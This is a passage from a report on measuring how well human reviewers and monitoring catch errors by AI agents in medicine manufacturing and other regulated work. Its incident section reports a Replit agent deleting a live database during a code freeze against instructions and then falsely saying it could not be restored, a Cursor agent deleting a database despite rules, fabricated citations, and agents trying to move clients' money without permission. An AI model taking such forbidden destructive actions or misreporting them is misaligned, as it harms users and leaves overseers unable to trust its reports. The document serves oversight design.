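The usual advice is to have reviewers form a judgement before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Judging first also gives the manufacturer a record of the reviewer's initial view, which shows any change of mind. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or second opinion. Judging first is probably worth the time for reports from high-risk areas, where a reviewer has to read the original records anyway.

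Cited sources help people accept good advice, but can also make bad advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the sources shown supported the AI's answer:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

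The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a quality unit should not treat the presence of citations as a safeguard. Reviewers need to open the source and check whether it supports the classification. The unit can test whether they do this by planting drafts with citations that look relevant but don't support it.

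A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, provides some support for confidence signals. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

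The trial can't show which of the two parts produced the effect. Half the recommendations were wrong, so warnings were often warranted. With an agent that errs in 2% of reports, most lights would be green, and a green light on a wrong answer could make the reviewer less careful. The unit should therefore measure how often reviewers catch errors that the signal missed, as well as their overall score.

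A second reviewer can catch what the first misses, particularly if their experience differs. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. Any of the other five would have caught it as a second reviewer. However, this was one fairly conspicuous error, and two people reading the same draft are likely to miss the same subtle ones.

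### AI systems as checkers

Tests of AI checkers can be much larger than tests of human reviewers, because researchers can plant hundreds of errors and run every system on all of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 in papers about AI, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with false or faulty citations.

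| Checker | Planted errors found | Flags that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, worst system | 30% | Not measured |
| Litvak, best system | 71% | Not measured |
| Litvak, all systems pooled | 93% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | 83%, on real papers |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 84% | About 41% |

The last figure follows from the F1 score of 55.0% that Liu and colleagues report, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. About six in ten flags were therefore false alarms. False alarms take up time, and people tend to stop using a checker that keeps raising them. Choosing a checker requires knowing its false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, since a program that flagged every report would catch every error.

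Detection also depends on how subtle the error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors, while the openly available models it tested found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. In legal work, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), checkers reliably find cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but not wrong page references or misdescribed content. A deviation report with the wrong class is more like the errors that are harder to find, because nothing in it may look out of place.

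A checker may also find a fault but misjudge how serious it is. In *To Err Is Human*, human reviewers rated 86 of 263 genuine mistakes as more substantive. The AI checker gave that rating to only 62 of the 86, so it underrated 28% of the mistakes that people thought serious. Rating mistakes in this way is similar to grading deviations.

Litvak's systems together missed 7 errors, while the best single system missed 29, so different systems can complement each other. They were not independent, though, and other studies have found considerable overlap between models' mistakes. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, meaning that Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People also find omissions hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical notes, explains that the reader has to recognise what is absent. A required list of facts,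 such as who was in the room and which doors were open, would help more than another checker of the same text.

Some checkers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for checking, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Does requiring human review give false comfort?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect, but requiring it makes a poor system look acceptable and lets its vendor and owner blame the reviewer when it fails. He recommended that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

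Much of the experimental evidence supports the first step of this argument. Reviewers who catch 20–45% of errors are a weak safeguard, and a signature on each report hides that weakness. But review sometimes works very well. In *For the record*, it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Overreliance also doesn't always appear in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot were not detectably different from other doctors' notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught errors.

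These results probably differ largely because of what the reviewer knows. A doctor correcting a dictated note knows what she meant to say, but a radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has no such independent knowledge to check against, so a confident suggestion has more influence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise finds that people defer more as output becomes harder to verify. For deviation reports, this favours a reviewer who was on the production line that night or has the pressure log open over someone in another building who reads only the draft.

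Green's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that requires a person to check output but doesn't address how well they check. It is much weaker against an organisation that has measured its reviewers' performance and can show the results. It also doesn't settle what should replace poor review. Removing an unreliable reviewer without improving the agent would let through even the errors that the reviewer now catches.

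### How an organisation can measure its own detection rate

In the trials, reviewers caught anywhere from about 20% to well above 80% of errors, depending on the task, the reviewers and the errors involved. Because detection rates vary so much, a manufacturer cannot substitute a published rate for its own. The most direct way to measure that rate is to plant wrong classifications in the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

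An expert first uses the original records to work out the right class for each report in a set of real reports. A coordinator then replaces some of the agent's drafts with wrong but plausible ones, modelled on mistakes the agent has made. Reviewers know that drafts are sometimes replaced, but not when. The coordinator keeps a list of the planted drafts and stops each one before it takes effect or enters the official record, which an inspector must be able to trust. For each planted draft, the coordinator notes whether the reviewer noticed the error and which class she signed, because people don't always correct the errors they notice.

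Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors. Their measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. If the agent makes 100 errors a year and staff correct 95% of caught errors in time, as assumed earlier, between about 16 and 35 errors would escape each year. Critical deviations labelled "minor" need a separate count. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of those, the unit would have to plant 59, and reviewers would have to catch every one.

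Planting so many errors can change the reviewer behaviour being measured. If the agent errs in 2% of 2,000 reports a year, adding 60 planted errors raises the share of wrong drafts to 5%, and reviewers who encounter more errors may check more carefully. Spreading the 60 over two years would disturb the work less, but the results would arrive later and the agent might have changed by then. A practical compromise is to plant many errors during the trial, when somebody is still redoing the work, then continue at a low rate in live use and watch for a decline in the share that reviewers catch.

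The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tests whether AI audit reports help researchers find mistakes, gives every participant the same paper with the same 36 inserted errors and one hour to review it. A fixed set of errors is good for comparing two ways of reviewing, but it is weaker evidence of how people perform in ordinary work, where they aren't expecting a test and have other things to do.

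The second method uses the agent's natural errors instead of artificial ones. An expert who has not seen the draft redoes a random selection of reports that reviewers have already signed, and compares the results. However, 200 reports from an agent with a 5% error rate would contain only about ten errors, too few for a precise estimate. The expert can also miss errors. If the expert finds 15 errors and the reviewers had caught 10 of them, the reviewers' detection rate appears to be 67%, but this leaves out any errors that both missed.

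That gap can be large. In the earlier example, a check catches 95% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so its true detection rate is 57.5%. Comparing it with a second check that has the same strengths would suggest a rate of 82%, because the second check also finds mainly easy errors. The expert should therefore work from the pressure logs, laboratory results and interviews, so that errors that were hard to see in the draft are not equally hard for the expert to find.

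## Observation of agents in use

A weakness of both archived cases and planted errors is that somebody chose them. An organisation can also observe how the agent handles whatever cases arrive. It can do this in four ways, listed from least to most reliance on the agent: parallel running, limited release, live use with sampled review, and live use with only continuous monitoring.

### Parallel running

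In parallel running, the agent classifies each deviation report on the day it arrives, and the quality unit classifies the same report as usual, without seeing the agent's answer. Only the unit's classification takes effect, so the agent's mistakes harm nobody. The agent has to work with reports as operators file them, including those with no pressure log and those about a machine installed last week. The unit also learns how often the agent can't open a record it needs or receives something that isn't a deviation report.

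Three months of observation would yield about 500 reports but only ten critical ones, far too few to show that the miss rate is low. When the agent and the unit disagree, either could be wrong.

Sweden's medicines regulator tested software that picks out serious cases among reports of drug side effects. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on old reports, stopped training it, and tested it on 3,443 reports from the next six months. The model agreed with the agency's records on 82.7% of these reports but found only 65.8% of the serious ones, missing about 400 of 1,170.

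Two experienced assessors then classified another 200 reports using the same text the model was given. Their classifications matched the agency's records for 78% and 80% of the reports, and the model's matched for 78.5%. In several cases the assessors and the model agreed with each other but not with the records. Bergman and colleagues think the records were probably wrong in those cases, because the agency never downgrades a report filed as serious, even if nothing in the text supports that label.

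The model's overall accuracy was close to human level, but it found only 66% of the reports recorded as serious, while the assessors found 77% and 74%. A quality unit would care more about that gap than about overall accuracy. It should have a third person settle each disagreement between the agent and the staff from the original records, and also check some cases where they agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

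Parallel running can't show whether reviewers would catch the errors in an agent's drafts, because the reviewers don't see the drafts.

### Tools that medicines regulators use themselves

Regulators also need evidence when they adopt AI, but they have published more about what their tools do than about how well they work. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes Scientific Explorer, which searches the agency's past scientific advice, and AI@MPA, a set of six applications from the Swedish regulator. It also mentions tools that screen scientific literature for side effects and sort safety reports. It gives no accuracy figures for any of these tools. The Swedish test is more informative. Bergman and colleagues add that the French health authorities already use a simpler classifier for side-effect reports.

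Many of these tools find or draft text for an assessor, who can open the source. In *AI in clinical trials*, Westman, the Swedish regulator's head of AI, warned in 2025 that large language models are "easy to overestimate" and that simpler models still did most of the useful work.

Confidentiality can make such tools harder to check later. Doyle's *AI@MPA toolbox* lists immediate deletion of uploaded information among the safeguards. This protects companies' secrets, but anyone who wants to re-examine an answer a year later will need to get the input from somewhere else.

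### Limited release

In a limited release, the agent's output takes effect for a small set of cases chosen in advance, such as all reports from one packaging area for three months. Because reviewers are now working on drafts that will be used, the unit can measure how carefully they read them and how long corrections take. It can also see whether other people change their behaviour, which no test on set tasks would show. For example, operators who know that software reads their reports might write shorter ones, or stop telephoning the quality unit about their concerns.

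The best place to start depends on the task, because an agent's success can vary widely within one organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The breakdown by type of work matters more for deciding what to release. Figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

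| Type of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

An organisation that looked only at the average might release the agent for work where it fails three times in four.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the upward trend may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to half of it, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even though the agents had not improved. A plant's success rate would rise in the same way if supervisors learned to keep the difficult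 reports for themselves.

In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, and left out uncertain cases. These exclusions could have raised or lowered the success rate. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so the unaided success rate for tasks of that length was less than half the reported rate.

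Even so, such records are a useful correction to benchmarks. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since benchmark times assume a generally skilled programmer and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a three- or fourfold gap. These are open-ended research tasks, though, and the gap may well be smaller for a bounded task like classifying deviations.

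A company with several plants can learn more from a limited release by starting the agent at different times in different plants. It can then compare the change at each plant when it starts with the change at plants still waiting, which separates the agent's effect from anything that affects every plant that month. Choosing the order at random also avoids deliberately starting with the keenest managers, whose results might have improved anyway.

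Organisations usually release an agent on the easy cases first. Good results in the packaging area therefore say little about the sterile filling area.

### Why correction logs understate errors

Once the agent is in live use, the cheapest record of its mistakes is the log of outputs that reviewers overturned. The log leaves out every error that nobody caught. If reviewers overturn 2% of outputs and catch half of all errors, the true error rate is 4%:

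true error rate = share of outputs rightly overturned ÷ detection rate

A falling overturn rate is ambiguous. It may drop from 2% to 1% because the agent makes half as many errors or because reviewers catch half as many.

The problem is worse when nobody has a reason to object to a wrong output. If a bank lets an agent close money-laundering alerts, criminals won't complain when the agent wrongly closes alerts about them. An audit client may not much want to point out a misstatement that the auditor's agent missed.

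The remedy is to independently re-examine a random sample of outputs, including those nobody questioned, using the same procedure that measures reviewers' detection rate. The sample should be drawn after sign-off so that neither the agent nor the reviewer can treat those cases differently.

Suppose an agent made 2,000 classifications last year, and reviewers rightly overturned 40 and accepted the other 1,960. An expert re-examines 300 of the accepted ones and finds six errors. That suggests reviewers missed about 39 errors in the year, so the agent's true error rate is close to 4%, twice the 2% recorded in the review log. Because the expert found only six errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 14 to 84 missed errors. Even the lower end puts the true error rate at 2.7%.

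Figures on use and satisfaction can't substitute for measuring an agent's errors. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That is good evidence that they find the model useful, but it doesn't measure errors. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency lists the handling of individual drug-safety reports, including coding, translation and medical review, among the types of AI use that applicants such as drug companies have discussed with regulators, but the entry gives no results. Before giving weight to a vendor's success rate, a quality unit should ask who determined the right answers and whether they examined any outputs that reviewers had already accepted.

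### Doubled output with no rise in reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed studies of AI in ordinary use, followed 802 software developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise.

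He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which it is, but it is weaker evidence that the error rate stayed the same. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore don't reflect undiscovered faults or code that works but will be hard to maintain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

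The study's other measures are mixed. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, which suggests that the changes weren't causing immediate trouble. But the researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and they couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

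At the plant, reopening a deviation file is the equivalent of a revert. If the share of reopened files stays flat after the agent takes over, the quality unit has to find out whether anybody was still checking the files.

Open-source projects also show less review of work done with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors close most pull requests written by people with AI without any explicit review. A correction log would have no entries for those changes, however bad they were. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account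 for most of it. A quality unit should therefore look at each person's review rate as well as the average.

### Drift and changes of model

An agent can get worse at its job after a good trial. Drift means changes that make earlier results a poor guide to current work. The reports may change because the plant starts making a new product. The right answers may change because the company redefines a major deviation, so that last year's correct class is now wrong. The agent itself may change because its supplier updates the model.

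The Swedish study contains a clear case of the first kind. From early 2021, the agency received a surge of reports about Covid-19 vaccines, with a very different mix of serious and minor cases because it gave priority to the serious ones. Bergman and colleagues left these reports out of both training and testing. That was sensible for comparing models, but the published accuracy therefore does not cover the surge, when automatic sorting would have been most useful.

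Continuous monitoring means tracking the agent's inputs and outputs all the time, so that changes show up before the next round of re-examination. Some changes are visible immediately, such as shorter reports, more empty fields or an unfamiliar machine. The share of reports in each class can also reveal a change, but it is noisy. The deviation agent should label three or four reports critical in an average month. By chance alone it would label none in about one month in 28, so a single month with none means little. Two in a row would happen by chance only about once in 800 pairs of months, so somebody should investigate. A normal count is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may be labelling the wrong reports critical.

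Rerunning a fixed set of archived reports every month is useful, even if the supplier has announced no change. If the agent's answers get worse, the model, its instructions or its tools have changed. If those answers stay as good but the expert finds more errors in live work, it is more likely that the reports or the rules have changed.

The effect of a new model is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Three new models came out during the study by He and colleagues, but the company's records didn't show which one a developer had used. When the researchers tested for a jump in output after each release, they found an equally large jump after an invented release date in a month with no new model. Use of AI was growing so fast that output seemed to jump at any date. This is another reason to record which version handled each report. The quality unit should avoid changing the agent's instructions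 in the same month as the model. It should also ask the supplier for advance notice and for access to the old version during the changeover, so that the new version can start in parallel running.

The European Medicines Agency names continuous monitoring of AI among the areas that need more research funding.

### When to reduce reliance

The quality unit should decide in advance which signals will reduce its reliance on the agent, because by the time one appears, people will have got used to the saved hours. For an agent that acts while a person samples its work, the list might look like this:

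| Signal | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The expert finds a critical deviation labelled minor | One bad case, or a repeated fault | Review every report from that area and search for similar cases |
| Reviewers overturn fewer outputs, but the expert finds as many errors | Reviewers are checking less carefully | Cut each reviewer's workload and plant more errors |
| Answers to the archived reports change | A new model, or altered tools or instructions | Return to parallel running until somebody explains the change |
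| The plant starts using a new machine, product or report form | The earlier evidence may not apply | Have a person classify those reports first |
| The agent opens files or takes actions outside its task | Wrong permissions, or an attempt to get round a check | Suspend the agent and read its logs |

Reducing reliance on an agent should take less evidence than increasing it, because an unnecessary month of full review wastes some staff time, while a month of missed contamination could injure patients. But if the triggers are so sensitive that they return the agent to full review every few weeks for no good reason, staff will start to treat the alarms as a nuisance.

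The plant also needs people to do the extra checking. At half an hour per report, reading one in ten takes about 100 hours a year, and reading all of them takes 1,000. A plant that has moved its experienced reviewers to other work can suspend the agent in a minute, but it may then have nobody to classify the reports.

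## Failures found by inspectors, clients and investigators

Inspectors, clients and opponents sometimes find failures that everyone inside an organisation missed. Published accounts describe three kinds: outputs that contain something false, outputs that lack something they should contain, and actions that nobody permitted the agent to take. Each kind needs different checks.

### The FDA's letter to Purolea

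The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, in October 2025. It issued a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes the letter as the agency's first about AI.

Purolea used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. Nobody at the firm reviewed these documents adequately. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), an ordinary manufacturing rule that gives the quality unit its authority over procedures and specifications. The rule doesn't mention AI and is separate from the FDA's proposed framework for judging whether an AI model is credible.

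Purolea had also sold its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product to specification. When the inspectors pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known of the requirement and that, in the FDA's summary, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, the FDA requires that any output or recommendation from an agent be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. The firm had already stopped making drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market. The FDA asked how Purolea would verify their quality, and told it to confirm that it would act quickly, for example with a recall, if any proved substandard.

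AI was only one of Purolea's problems. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released products without testing them for microbes, and accepted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. It would probably have got into trouble whoever wrote its procedures. The FDA's letter also doesn't identify any particular error in the AI-written documents, so it is weak evidence about how well agents write them, but much better evidence that the FDA will hold a manufacturer responsible for what its agent leaves out.

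### Wrong output that passed review

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates welfare penalties. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that do not exist.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released in *FOI 25-26/084*. The client had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used it for two small publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. The results looked finished because a false footnote can have an author, a publisher and page numbers, just as a real one does.

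The staff had taken a course on responsible AI use, which covered the need to compare AI output with the sources. Deloitte wrote in September that a review had corrected some errors but not all. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that appropriate review processes "were not followed". It is hard to tell from the two letters whether reviewers looked for false citations and missed them, or never looked. Deloitte would need a better checking method in the first case and a way to ensure that people use the existing one in the second.

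Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, drew attention to the errors, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). A journalist raised them with the client on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report. In an email included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, the journalist also wrote that Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. Reviewers can find an invented book by searching a catalogue, but they have to read a real article to check whether it supports the claim.

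Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Its chief risk officer directed an independent review, which led to a corrected version of the report in September. The client published another corrected version in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department doesn't explain what was wrong this time, so the remaining mistakes may have been unrelated to AI.

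Law firms have had similar failures. According to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the leading US firm filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing false citations on 9 April 2026, and opposing lawyers pointed out the errors. The firm had compulsory training and a manual with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". In its letter to the judge, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), the firm admitted that staff hadn't followed the AI policy and that a separate citation review had missed the errors. The firm made about 40 corrections, some to ordinary human mistakes.

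An Illinois case shows that a brief can go through several reviewers without anyone checking its citations. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner who put text from ChatGPT into a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm investigated and admitted that one case was invented. Its opponents then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support what the brief claimed.

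More AI review does not replace opening the source. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but 14 of the 60 cases it cited still did not exist. He kept filing false citations after the court challenged him, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which ended the client's defence.

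### Missing output

In 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general reached an agreement with the car insurer GEICO over a cancelled policy. An AI tool had selected a new customer for further review, and GEICO asked her for documents. She believed she had sent them, but GEICO cancelled her policy without adequate notice, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She unknowingly drove uninsured. The investigation began with her complaint (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion*).

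The tool may have been right to select her, but the process lacked a clear warning later on. A test of the tool's accuracy could therefore have given a perfect score without revealing the problem. A better notice now can protect other customers, but the journeys she has already made remain uninsured.

A larger case comes from banking, though it may not have involved AI. In October 2026, US authorities fined Bank of America $1.2 billion over failures in its monitoring for financial crime. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the bank's system captured from 2019 to 2023 never went to an investigator. The system followed fixed rules. After an analyst cleared an alert as a false alarm, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, so one wrong clearance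 could be repeated indefinitely.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading a draft. A reviewer can look up each footnote, but nothing in the draft will alert her to a missing requirement, and the draft may even read better without it. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, warns lawyers about confidently worded AI summaries that omit one of the factors in a legal test.

This limits what the FDA's remedy could achieve at Purolea. A reviewer who had never heard of process validation could read every procedure carefully, find nothing false and approve them all. To catch such an omission, the reviewer would have to list what the regulations require a manufacturer to have and check the agent's work for each item, though this would still miss any requirement left off the list.

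Comparing totals can also reveal missing records, which closer reading of the existing ones would not. Bank of America could have compared the number of alerts its system raised with the number that reached an investigator. A drug manufacturer could compare the alarms in its pressure logs with the deviation reports on file. If the logs contain 30 alarms that required a report and the files contain 26 reports, four reports are missing.

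### Unauthorised action

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he had asked it to build the front end for a database of business contacts. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

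The main safeguard was written instructions, including one to show every proposed change before making it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025). Separation is a much stronger control, because an agent with no access to live data can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. Likewise, a quality unit that doesn't want its agent to alter approved records should give it read-only access to them.

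The agent then replied that it could not restore the data. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. If he had kept believing the agent, he would have lost data that was easy to recover. An organisation should therefore rehearse its own recovery procedure and not rely on the agent to judge whether an action is reversible.

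The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". That statement is poor evidence of why it deleted the database, since it is text generated by a model that was wrong about the rollback. Investigators need the log of its actions and a record of the permissions it had at the time.

In a later case like Replit's, an agent from the coding company Cursor deleted another company's database in 2026 despite rules against destructive actions, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

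### What case reports cannot show

The same questions about five of these cases give the following answers:

| Case | Task given to the AI | Did the work look complete? | Existing check | Who found the failure, and when | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea | Write specifications, procedures and production records | Apparently, to the firm | No adequate review | FDA inspectors, after the drugs went on sale | Production stopped, but some drugs remained on the market |
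| Deloitte | Shorten a case summary and complete citations | Yes | Staff review, which failed or which people skipped | An academic, within seven weeks | The text and part of the fee |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Help prepare a court motion | Yes | An AI policy and a citation review | Opposing lawyers, about a week after filing | The text |
| GEICO | Select customers for review | Yes | Not public | The customer, after losing her cover | Future practice, but not her uninsured driving |
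| Replit | Build a front end for a database | No, it deleted the database | Written instructions | The user, on day nine | The data, by rollback |

In four of the five cases, an outsider found the failure. A detection rate for internal checks estimated from published incidents would be too low, because the public seldom hears about the errors those checks stop.

A few near misses do become public. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the broker blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft, but this became known only because the lawyer then asked Anthropic's Claude to fix the draft and filed the result without reading it, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down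 on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.

Case reports can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how much work was done without incident. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court documents with AI fabrications, which had 1,870 entries by 11 August 2026, according to Sugar. That would be about 0.2% of the total if lawyers and litigants had filed a million documents written with AI, but nearly 4% if they had filed 50,000. Charlotin relies partly on other people to send him cases, so the number of entries can also grow because more people are looking.

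People find errors most easily when they have a reason to look for them. A lawyer gains from finding a false citation in an opponent's brief, but few readers have that kind of motive to check a consultant's report. Deloitte's report on health care for a Canadian province came out in May 2025, and a news outlet found suspected AI errors in it only in November, according to Fortune (2025). After the Australian case, the country's Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it knew that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to a press report reposted by Media Dragon (2025). Deloitte can't answer that question from known incidents, and would have to check a random sample of its other reports against their sources.

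Published cases are more useful for choosing which errors to plant when testing reviewers. A quality unit could, for example, give its reviewers an investigation that leaves out a mandatory step. It can also record its own near misses, including each wrong classification a reviewer corrected in time, along with who noticed it and what revealed the error.

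## Rules for developing and making medicines

The manufacturing rule that the FDA applied to Purolea holds a quality unit responsible for its AI agents' work, but does not specify how much evidence the unit needs before it uses an agent. American and European regulators have each drafted an answer, but neither draft was final in autumn 2026. Both deal mainly with AI models that do not change after they are trained and tested.

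### The FDA's credibility framework

The US FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These include decisions a manufacturer makes to comply with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the official standards for making medicines. The guidance is not binding, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law.

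What a company has to establish is credibility, meaning trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role and scope, including what other evidence people will use beside it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
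5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

"Classifies deviation reports" would be too vague a description for step 2. A usable one would be "proposes a class for each deviation report from the packaging area, which a specialist compares with her own classification, made from the original records".

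Model risk combines ratings of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The consequence rating doesn't depend on how the company uses the model, so adding a check can lower only the influence rating.

The FDA gives the example of an injectable drug in multidose vials. An AI system examines images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for instance because staff can't withdraw the amount on the label, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing the batch. Because of this independent test, the decision does not rest on the model alone, so the model's influence is low.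 High consequence and low influence together make the model risk medium.

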